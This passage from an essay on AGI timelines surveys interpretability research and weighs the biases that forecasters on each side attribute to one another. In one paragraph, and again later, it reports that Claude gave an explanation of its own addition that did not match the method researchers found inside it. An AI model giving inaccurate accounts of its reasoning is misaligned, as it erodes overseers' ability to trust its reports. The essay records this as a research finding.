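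Sceptics who say that deep learning will stop short of AGI because it lacks some ingredient are also relying on a theory that nobody has. Both sides should consider a wider range of dates. That makes an early date less likely for someone who had expected AGI in about five years, but more likely for someone who was nearly certain it was more than 50 years away.

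## What researchers find inside trained networks

Researchers who look inside trained networks sometimes find tricks, but they have also found an exact method of addition that nobody programmed, a running record of a board game, and a fairly good map of Manhattan. These findings are some evidence against the idea that networks seem intelligent mainly because nobody can see how they work. If that were true, researchers should mostly find tricks.

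### Clever Hans

Researchers use "Clever Hans" for a program that gets right answers from a cue unrelated to the task. The name comes from a horse in Berlin who, around 1904, seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was reacting to small, unintended movements by the questioner. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

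The best-known program of this kind was an image classifier that recognised horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, worked backwards from its score for "horse" and divided the score among the pixels that contributed to it. In some pictures, most of the score came from the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. The program no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

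The program was an older kind of classifier, although people often cite this case against neural networks. The researchers also examined a deep network that did well on the same test, and found that this network relied on the horse and rider.

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a military Humvee using a few minutes of his own driving. The network steered well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he tested the network on many different images and found that it had used the grass beside the road to tell where the road went, and there was no grass on the bridge. As with texture in photographs, the shortcut came from the training data.

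### An exact method for addition

Other researchers, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, try to identify the computations themselves. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely how a small network does one kind of addition. The sums wrap round as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2, but with 113 hours instead of 12. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

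The network's method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The numbers 9 and 5 become angles of 270° and 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, so it combines two angles with a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total. The right answer, 2, scores 1 because there is no gap. But 1 and 3 are only 30° away and score 0.87. On a 113-hour clock, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort.

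The network solves this with several clocks whose hands move at different speeds. Suppose the hand of a second 12-hour clock moves 150° for each hour. The right answer scores 1 on this clock too, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives the right answer 2 and every other answer at most 1. The real network used five speeds. It did no better than chance when the researchers removed those five from its calculations, and slightly better than before when they removed everything else.

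In its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers, much like the lookup table in Chollet's example. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the trigonometric method, but its score on new sums hardly changed. Then it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Training had constantly pushed the weights to be small, which favoured the trigonometric method because it needs smaller weights overall than memorising does. No one could have told from the network's answers to the training sums alone whether it was memorising or using the trigonometric method.

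### Arithmetic by partial rules

Language models seem to do arithmetic less elegantly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied several models, mainly a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They gave it a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one internal part with that part's output for a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. The parts that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, where the model produced the answer, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's units, were enough.

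Each of these units typically follows a partial rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose another unit favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer, satisfies all three rules. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They could match 91% of the important units to recognisable rules. Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

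The trigonometric network also adds up partial hints, since each of its clocks raises the scores of several answers. But its clocks work for every pair of numbers, whereas the language model's rules have gaps. For example, a unit that responds to most even numbers may not respond to 226. When the model was wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant rules, but together they didn't raise the right answer's score enough.

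Nikankin and colleagues suggested that improving models' mathematical ability might require fundamental changes to training and design. Models have since improved greatly at mathematics, largely through reinforcement learning, which supports the suggestion about training but not the one about design. The researchers also note that the models they studied process a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard for them to use the digit-by-digit method that children learn.

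In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that the model estimated the total along one path and computed the last digit along another. When they asked how it got 95, the model's answer described carrying the one, which did not match the method they had found.

### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, each move flips lines of the opponent's discs, so the board depends on the whole history of the game. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of moves, such as "C4, C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves. To test whether the network's internal numbers encoded the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts a fact from those numbers. The probe correctly identified what was on most squares. When the researchers changed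 the internal numbers so that the probe's output matched a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in all seven language models they trained on the game. These results count against Constantin's doubt that networks would form concepts without anyone designing them to.

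A probe's accuracy can be misleading, though, because someone who ignored every flip could still guess much of the board correctly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes with this kind of guessing. A simple probe for black and white discs was right 74.5% of the time, which was worse than such guessing. But a simple probe for "mine" and "theirs" was right 98.6% of the time and closed 92% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, so the network does compute the flips.

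Researchers still disagree about how OthelloGPT works out which player holds each square. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, argues that the network applies many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. According to one rule, if a player moves at A4 and the squares B4 and C4 aren't blank, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers have to correct it. The network's first choice of move is illegal about once in 10,000 times, whereas a short program that followed the rules of Othello would never choose an illegal move.

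Commenters replied that a network of this design could hardly do it any other way. Working out the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers, so it has to do many checks at once. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like many local checks to someone watching the chip. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain the errors, since a complete method would make none, however many steps it did at once. The errors show that the network keeps track of the board only approximately.

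### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-west. The networks learned to give a legal next turn nearly every time, and 97% of one network's routes were the shortest possible.

Making legal turns is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chose columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping any record of the board. So they used a stricter test, which compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a correct map should accept the same directions after either one. The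 best network passed only about half the time.

The researchers also drew the street map that this network's routes implied. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain these flaws, because the researchers got a much better map when they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate.

But they had judged the map only by the routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found that it did have a good map and used it. Nearly every intersection had its own distinct pattern of internal numbers. In 200 tests, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with the pattern for another intersection. The network then gave the right turn for the new position 93% of the time, which it never did without the change.

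The network gets lost because the patterns for about 4,500 intersections overlap. On long routes unlike those in its training, the pattern for the taxi's true position weakens, and a similar pattern for another intersection can replace it. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct pattern, the network's success rate on routes with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Many routes still failed, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

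The networks trained on more efficient routes were different:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Valid routes when 1% of turns are random detours | Valid routes when 75% are | Intersections identified inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 69% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | Nearly 100% | 52% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 74% | 99.6% |

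The last column, from Beckmann and colleagues, gives the share of intersections that they could identify with at least 90% accuracy. The rest of the table comes from Vafa and colleagues, who saw the same thing in Othello. A network trained on random games still made legal moves after the researchers forced it to make unusual ones, while a network trained on championship games failed immediately.

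A network evidently learns more about the streets from wandering than from copying good routes. This supports Sutton's case for learning from experience. But language models train on text that is far more varied than a list of efficient taxi routes, so they may not have the same weakness.

### Planning and a shared workspace

Language models write one token at a time, but there is evidence that they can plan ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active inside it, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

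In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero similarly represents good future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations.

Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared store of information that all of them can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that language models, including Anthropic's Claude models, have developed something similar.

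They looked for it with a technique called the Jacobian lens. If h is the list of numbers inside the model at some layer, they calculate how a small change in h would affect the last layer, now or later in the text, and average this over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_last/∂h

The lens multiplies h by J and converts the result into scores for words, which gives a list of words that h makes the model more likely to say at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

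A shared store of this kind would help a system coordinate many skills, which Brian, the commenter on Baumann's post, thought might be the hardest part of building an AGI. But the store's presence doesn't show that the system coordinates them well. Gurnee and colleagues say that the resemblance to the brain is only partial, because the model has no clearly separate input processes and doesn't send information in loops within a single step.

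The claim needs outside checks because Anthropic was studying its own product, whose weights it keeps secret. Anthropic invited comments from several experts, which it introduces in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention that Anthropic was still revising the report while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model. It adds that the work does not show whether Claude has experiences.

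### What counts as a trick

People use shortcuts too. Someone who has to subtract 68 from 226 may subtract 70 and add 2, and drivers look at the edge of the road. The subtraction shortcut always works, so we don't call it a trick. Relying on the source tag was a trick because the tag had nothing to do with horses. Relying on the grass, as Pomerleau's network did, falls somewhere in between, since the edge of a road does show where the road goes. The network failed when the grass ended because it had nothing else to go by.

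Asking which changes would make a mechanism fail is therefore more useful than asking whether it is a trick. The horse classifier fails when someone removes a tag, which ought to make no difference. The language model's arithmetic rules are at least about numbers, and they usually give the right answer, but they get some sums wrong for no good reason. The trigonometric method is exact, but it works only for a clock with 113 hours.

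People also give false accounts of their own reasoning, as Claude did when it explained its addition. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. We don't know how much human skill would look like a bag of heuristics if researchers could examine people's neurons as closely as a network's units.

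### How far the methods reach

We can't tell from these cases what share of a network's abilities depends on tricks, because researchers choose what to study and are more likely to publish an elegant mechanism or an embarrassing shortcut than a messy result they couldn't explain. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Jacobian lens mainly finds concepts that a single token can express, and little of its output for the first third of the model makes sense.

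The results also depend on the method. In the taxi network trained on shortest routes, Vafa and colleagues used a probe that found the taxi's position 91% of the time, yet Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections. The two figures measure different things, and either alone would be misleading. A probe may also find information that the network doesn't use. In one case, a simple classifier could count objects from a model's visual tokens, but the model itself could not. Researchers get better evidence of what a network uses by changing its internal numbers and watching what happens. Even then, they may overlook a mechanism that doesn't match any pattern they recognise, as Nikankin and colleagues say of their own work.

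Researchers can't easily tell how much of what they find in small networks also holds in large ones. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand a single layer that did one task. Even networks trained on the same task can differ. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), some learn clock addition by another method, nicknamed "Pizza". But some of what Nanda and colleagues found also appears in larger models. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models use wave-like representations of numbers for addition, though Nikankin and colleagues think this is only part of how the models add.

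Researchers could explain one skill completely and still learn little about general intelligence. The map inside the taxi network explains how it finds its way around Manhattan and gives some reason to trust it on a new route there. But researchers would have to test the network to find out whether it could learn Boston from a week of driving.

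## Biases that each side attributes to the other

People who know the same test scores and the same research on the inner workings of networks still give dates for AGI that are decades apart. Each side tends to attribute the other's view to a bias, a tendency that would produce the belief whether or not it were true. A biased belief can still be true, as when a shopkeeper expects a hot summer only because he has bought too many sunhats, and the summer turns out hot.

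Researchers have looked for a few of these biases in people who forecast AI. They have found others only in different groups, such as students, and no measurements support some of the accusations.

### Treating the machine as a person

People who think neural networks are overrated often blame anthropomorphism. They also cite the ELIZA effect, named after Weizenbaum's imitation therapist, which is the tendency to think that a program understands because it can converse. Very little can lead people to see a mind. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and all but one described the shapes as living beings. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that about two thirds of 300 Americans attributed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT.

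Experts can do this too. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had long conversations with the company's LaMDA model and became convinced that it was sentient. Google disagreed and later fired him.

But the experiments on opacity found that attributing a mind to something is different from overrating its abilities, and neither is the same as expecting AGI soon. In the comments on *Thoughts on short timelines*, Matthew suggested that anthropomorphism might distort forecasts in a different way. He thought that people who picture AGI as a kind of person imagine one system suddenly becoming general. That could make them expect AGI too late as easily as too early, since no system would look general to them before then. Anthropomorphism is well established among the public, but its effect on AI forecasts is only alleged.

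### Who makes the forecasts

Self-selection can make a whole field too optimistic without anyone in it reasoning badly. Suppose that half of 1,000 equally well-informed students expect AGI in 20 years and half expect it in 60. If 10% of the first half and 2% of the second go to work on AGI, the field gets 50 people who expect it in 20 years and 10 who expect it in 60. A survey of the field would find that 83% expect AGI in 20 years. Baumann made this objection to relying on the effective altruists who study AI. People who think AGI is near have more reason to spend years thinking about it, and there is little outside evidence that these effective altruists are experts.

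The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, collected published predictions of human-level AI, and the research project AI Impacts sorted the people who made them into four groups. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates, and its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives the number of statements since 2000. The last two columns come from a later analysis by Stuart Armstrong, which covers a larger set of predictions.

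| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Self-selection could explain the 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers, but so could other factors. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) suggests that AGI researchers may know more because they are closer to the work, or that they may suffer from the planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate how long their own projects will take. Roger Buehler and colleagues found in 1994 that students who expected to finish a thesis in 34 days took 56 on average.

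Grace tried to tell the explanations apart by the pattern of the dates. The planning fallacy might shorten every forecast by the same proportion, so that AGI researchers' waiting times would look like other researchers' waiting times cut in half. Self-selection would leave mostly dates from the early part of the other researchers' range. Expertise might put the dates in a narrower band, or rule out some dates. With so few people, all three patterns roughly fit. AI Impacts concludes that self-selection probably makes AGI researchers' dates too early by up to two decades, but admits that expertise is hard to exclude.

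Predictions of early dates are also more likely to be recorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others will have no reason to, so someone who later collects predictions from the books will find only early ones.

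If self-selection and publication skew predictions early, surveys that include people who wouldn't otherwise have spoken up should give later dates. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, cites Donald Michie's 1973 poll of experts, in which only 17 of the 63 respondents expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 26 thought it would take more than 50. Grace also noticed that people who publish predictions tend to give earlier dates than people in surveys. This is reasonable evidence that published predictions lean early, although it doesn't show that the people surveyed were right.

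Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated predictions from an earlier version of the same collection and reported that experts and non-experts made much the same forecasts. For several years, forecasters could cite this finding, which seemed to make the biases described above irrelevant. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake, and the corrected groups look fairly different, as the table shows.

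Baumann also raised the possibility of groupthink. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found something like it in 2011, when they asked 144 students to estimate facts such as crime rates. When the students could see each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. Groupthink is harder to show in AI forecasts. In Katja Grace's surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. That could be herd behaviour, but ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and independent thinkers would have reacted to it as well.

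*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* accuses the people who promote early dates for AGI of being insular and closed to even gentle criticism, and compares them to a niche subculture. This is one critic's impression, and many of these people argue in public with critics such as Byrnes and Chollet. An outsider could also describe most small academic fields in much the same way.

### Just in time for the forecaster

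A common joke is that forecasters always put AGI shortly before their own deaths. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, it goes back to Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that the dates roughly matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

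The law is a good test for wishful thinking because it makes a definite prediction. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20, so age and waiting time would have a correlation of −1. In the MIRI collection the correlation is −0.017, which is practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala reached the same conclusion in another way. According to *AI timeline predictions*, an early summary of their work, Sotala took 65 predictions, assumed that the predictors would all live to 80, and checked whether AI would arrive before they died. About half would have lived to see it, and the predicted dates didn't cluster around their expected deaths.

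The two also found that over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. That distance is suspiciously convenient, because it is near enough to make the subject important but too far away for anyone to check the prediction soon. The pattern is strongest among the AGI researchers and futurists in the table, though, so self-selection may explain part of it.

Neither result rules out wishful thinking. AI Impacts points out that Maes studied a technology that might save people from death, whereas human-level AI wouldn't necessarily do so. Someone might also want AGI for the money or the excitement, and that wish wouldn't tie their forecast to their own lifespan. But the lifetime effect is one of the few biases in AI forecasters that researchers have looked for, and they didn't find it.

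### Money and status

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI safety at MIRI, argued in an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam* that social pressures would spread the belief that AGI is near whether or not it is. Companies and institutes that say AGI is near get attention and funding. Critics such as Marcus face hostility from other researchers, even when many of those researchers privately agree. People who expect AGI soon often say that they can't explain why, because a good explanation might help someone build it, so outsiders can't check their reasons. By "scam" Taylor meant a system with these effects, and she didn't claim that the people in it were knowingly lying.

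The readers who objected mostly accepted that such pressures exist. One said that someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressures in the other direction. Another said that many researchers remembered earlier collapses in AI funding and feared that wild promises would cause another, so they saw predicting a distant date as the respectable choice. The first reader also pointed out that most people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits. Someone replied that nonprofits and universities gain too, because people need their advice more when a technology seems powerful and dangerous.

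A bargaining experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) shows how a stake in the outcome can change a forecast. In each pair of students, one played a man injured in a road accident and the other played the driver he was suing. Both read the same documents about the case. Before negotiating, they predicted how much a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Among students who knew their roles while they read, those playing the injured man predicted about $18,500 more than those playing the driver. Among students who learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. A stake in the outcome evidently biases people mostly while they are taking in the evidence, and a reward for accuracy doesn't eliminate the bias.

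It therefore helps to know whether a forecaster formed a belief before or after acquiring a stake in it. In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg was already predicting AGI in the 2020s, so his stake in the company can't have caused that forecast. But his history is what self-selection would produce, since he helped found an AGI company after concluding that AGI was coming.

In April 2026, LeCun wrote that people like Amodei, who present AI as different in kind from earlier technologies, are either deluded or "biased by their vested interests in magnifying the impact of their work", according to Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei 'deluded'*. He was arguing about jobs, and said that on that subject the public should ignore AI researchers, including himself, and listen to labour economists.

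LeCun's interview with Forlini in October 2026 was more about the dangers of AI than about when AGI will arrive. He said that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that many people who work on AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism. He accused its followers in AI companies of paranoia that leads them to make bad decisions. Amodei denies belonging to the movement. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that in November LeCun also accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of AI for years so that governments would ban models whose weights anyone can download, which would leave Amodei in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated such a ban.

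These charges don't fit together very well, because a deluded person believes what he says, while someone who hypes dangers to keep control may not. LeCun also told Forlini that warning people that AI might kill everyone is the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which makes it an odd strategy for a self-interested company. He could answer that the warnings are meant for governments rather than customers. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun worries more about large companies shaping regulation to keep out small competitors than about extinction.

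A company that has to raise billions of dollars can do so more easily if investors think AGI is close, so its head has a financial incentive to predict it soon. The head will also hear from employees who joined because they think AGI is close. Nobody has measured how much these pressures affect company heads' forecasts. There is a large gap between their dates and those of AI researchers in general. As with Grace's AGI researchers, the gap could come from self-interest, self-selection or better information, and the people who know the most about unreleased models also have the most to gain.

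Baumann suggested looking at financial markets, where people lose money if they are wrong. In 2018 he thought that investors confidently dismissed the possibility of AGI within ten years. Investors have since become much more enthusiastic about AI companies, and sceptics now say the investors are biased. LeCun warned in June 2026 of a "big bubble explosion" unless the companies raise their prices.

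### The AI effect

The first bias attributed to sceptics is the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI in the 1970s, noticed that whenever a program learned to do something, critics said that this wasn't really thinking. Someone with this habit would never expect AGI soon, because they wouldn't count anything a machine did as progress.

The best-known experiments are by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023). They first found which human attributes people think AI shares, such as using language, using logic and recognising faces, and which they think it lacks, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. Other participants then read about advances in AI or about something unrelated, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes it seems to lack.

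This effect is real, but it doesn't establish the bias that critics of scepticism allege. The participants rated what makes someone human, and a person may value humour and love more after reading about AI without thinking any less of the AI's intelligence. They were also members of the public, so the experiments don't show that AI researchers change what they count as intelligence when they make forecasts.

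Researchers have sometimes changed their minds about what a task requires. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won its first game against the world champion, he said he realised that chess didn't require thought. Hofstadter was right, because Deep Blue could only play chess, although his change of mind looks like the AI effect. It would be a bias only if he would have changed his mind whatever the program was like.

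Chollet faces the same charge of moving the goalposts because he released a second and a third ARC-AGI test as models mastered the earlier ones. His defence is that he said in advance when he would stop. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, new tests are part of the procedure, and each success still counts because it makes the next test harder to write. But the standard may be too strict, because a system could do nearly all intellectual work and still be bad at reading analogue clocks.

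### Tests made for people

Anthropocentric bias is the mistake of denying that a system has an ability because it doesn't show or exercise it as a person would. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a version that first came up in research on animals, in which people compare another creature with an exaggerated picture of what humans can do. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) distinguish two ways of being unfair to language models. Researchers may overlook something in the test that keeps the model from showing what it can do, or they may dismiss the model's method because people don't use it, even though it works.

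Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind found a clear case of an unfair test. Earlier researchers had tested language models on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and not with the nearer word "cabinets". People did better than the models, which seemed to show that networks can't handle nested grammar. But only the people had been given examples to practise on beforehand. When Lampinen put a few examples before the question, a large model did better than the people had, even on sentences with deeper nesting. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences, so the study had overstated their ability in the way Buckner describes.

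In a more famous but less clear-cut case, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in June 2025 that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed to zero as puzzles got longer. Many sceptics took this as proof of a basic limit. In one puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat without anyone being left with the wrong company. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Another puzzle needed so many moves at the largest sizes that a model could run out of room to write them down. But the models had also failed on much smaller puzzles that do have solutions, so the mistakes in the test removed only some of the evidence for a limit.

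If supporters of neural networks could always blame the test, no failure would count as evidence against the networks. Lampinen's objection is convincing because he changed the test and the model then passed. Without a repaired test, anthropocentric bias is only a possible explanation for a model's failure.

The second kind of unfairness is harder to judge. Claude adds numbers along two paths and gets the right answer, so it would be prejudiced to say that it can't really add just because children do it differently. But the difference matters if Claude's method fails on numbers where the usual one would work. Cases like Lampinen's show that unfair tests of AI get published, which is stronger evidence than anyone has given for most of the biases in this section, but they don't show how many researchers expect AGI later as a result.

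### Curves and smoke

Another explanation for late dates is that people have a poor intuition for exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and asked them to estimate a later value. Five more steps of the same growth give about 22,000, but most people guessed far lower. Baumann's post had judged the pace of AI from recent results, and the first comment made the related objection that he was missing the growth in computation, which had been about tenfold a year since 2012.

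It is well established that people underestimate exponential growth when they rely on intuition, but AI forecasters seldom do, since they can plot the numbers. Exponential growth in computation also need not produce exponential growth in ability. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation adds five points to a test score. If computation grows tenfold a year, three years multiply it by a thousand but add only 15 points, and someone who knew nothing about computation and expected five points a year would have been right. The bias therefore applies to AI only if ability itself grows exponentially, or if something important happens at a certain score.

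In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that fear of looking foolish keeps people from saying that AGI is near. He began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had behaved independently, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38%. Each student saw the others staying calm and concluded that there was no emergency, or at least that it would be embarrassing to act as if there were one.

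Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He expects no such signal for AGI, so he thinks researchers would keep calling it distant until it was very close, each taking the others' calm as evidence that it was far off. Baumann's impression in 2018 fits this. He noticed that machine learning researchers gave AGI within ten years a real chance in some surveys, but most of those he dealt with dismissed it without seriously discussing it.

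Published predictions fit this explanation less well. If fear kept people from naming early dates in public, public predictions should be later than survey answers, but Grace found them to be earlier. Perhaps the people who publish predictions are those who don't mind looking foolish, or who have no scientific reputation to lose. Nobody has properly tested whether AI researchers have this fear, so it remains an allegation. The fear also depends on who a person's colleagues are, and someone at an AI company in 2026 may feel foolish saying that AGI is 40 years away.

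### Loyalty to another approach

LeCun's opponents can answer his charge of vested interests by pointing to his own company, AMI Labs. In *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) of TNW noted that he was raising money for it when he warned of a bubble. Chollet and Goertzel also lead organisations that work on their own approaches. Each of them would gain if investors lost faith in language models.

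Attachment of this kind affects research in other fields. In studies that compare two kinds of psychotherapy, the one the researchers prefer tends to do better. Thomas Munder and colleagues (2013) combined the results of 30 reviews and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the researchers' preference and the outcome. Part of this correlation may not come from bias, because researchers come to prefer treatments that work. AI research has the same problem whenever a company designs the test on which its own system beats a rival, as Vicarious did with Breakout.

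For AI forecasts, however, the evidence is again about when people formed their views. LeCun was criticising language models before he started his own company, while he worked at Meta, so his opinion went against the interest of an employer that was spending heavily on them. Marcus's criticisms of neural networks go back to the 1990s. A long public record creates a different pressure, because admitting a mistake becomes more embarrassing every year. This applies equally to people who have long predicted that scaling will work, and no one has measured the effect in either group.

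### What a charge of bias can prove

When a person's word is the only evidence for a claim, bias makes it weaker evidence, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much weaker. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, and the head of an AI company says that it is coming. If he would say so with 95% probability when it is true and 80% when it is false, his statement raises the estimate only to about 23%. If a researcher with no stake would say so with probabilities of 70% and 20%, her statement raises it to about 47%. The company head would be far more informative if he said that AGI was not coming, which would lower the estimate to about 6% on the same numbers.

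An argument is different, because anyone can check it. Amodei argues that models have improved smoothly with computation and will continue to do so. Readers can check the first claim against the models' record and the second by examining his reasoning, and his shares don't affect either. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him to the error. Taylor was unusually open about having rejected early AGI on other grounds before she used bias to explain why others believed in it. She wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing.

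Arguments often contain testimony. Readers can check the Lean proofs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts without trusting the company, but they have to take its word for how much help the model had. A biased person can also mislead by reporting only the successes, even if everything they say is true. Knowing someone's interests is therefore a good reason to look for missing evidence, though the search may turn up nothing.

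One reader of the essay had shared Taylor's suspicion of the hype, but returned to the discussion six years later and wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about the practical effects of AI. The enthusiasts of 2019 had been right that people underrated AI, whatever their incentives and even though some of their arguments were bad.

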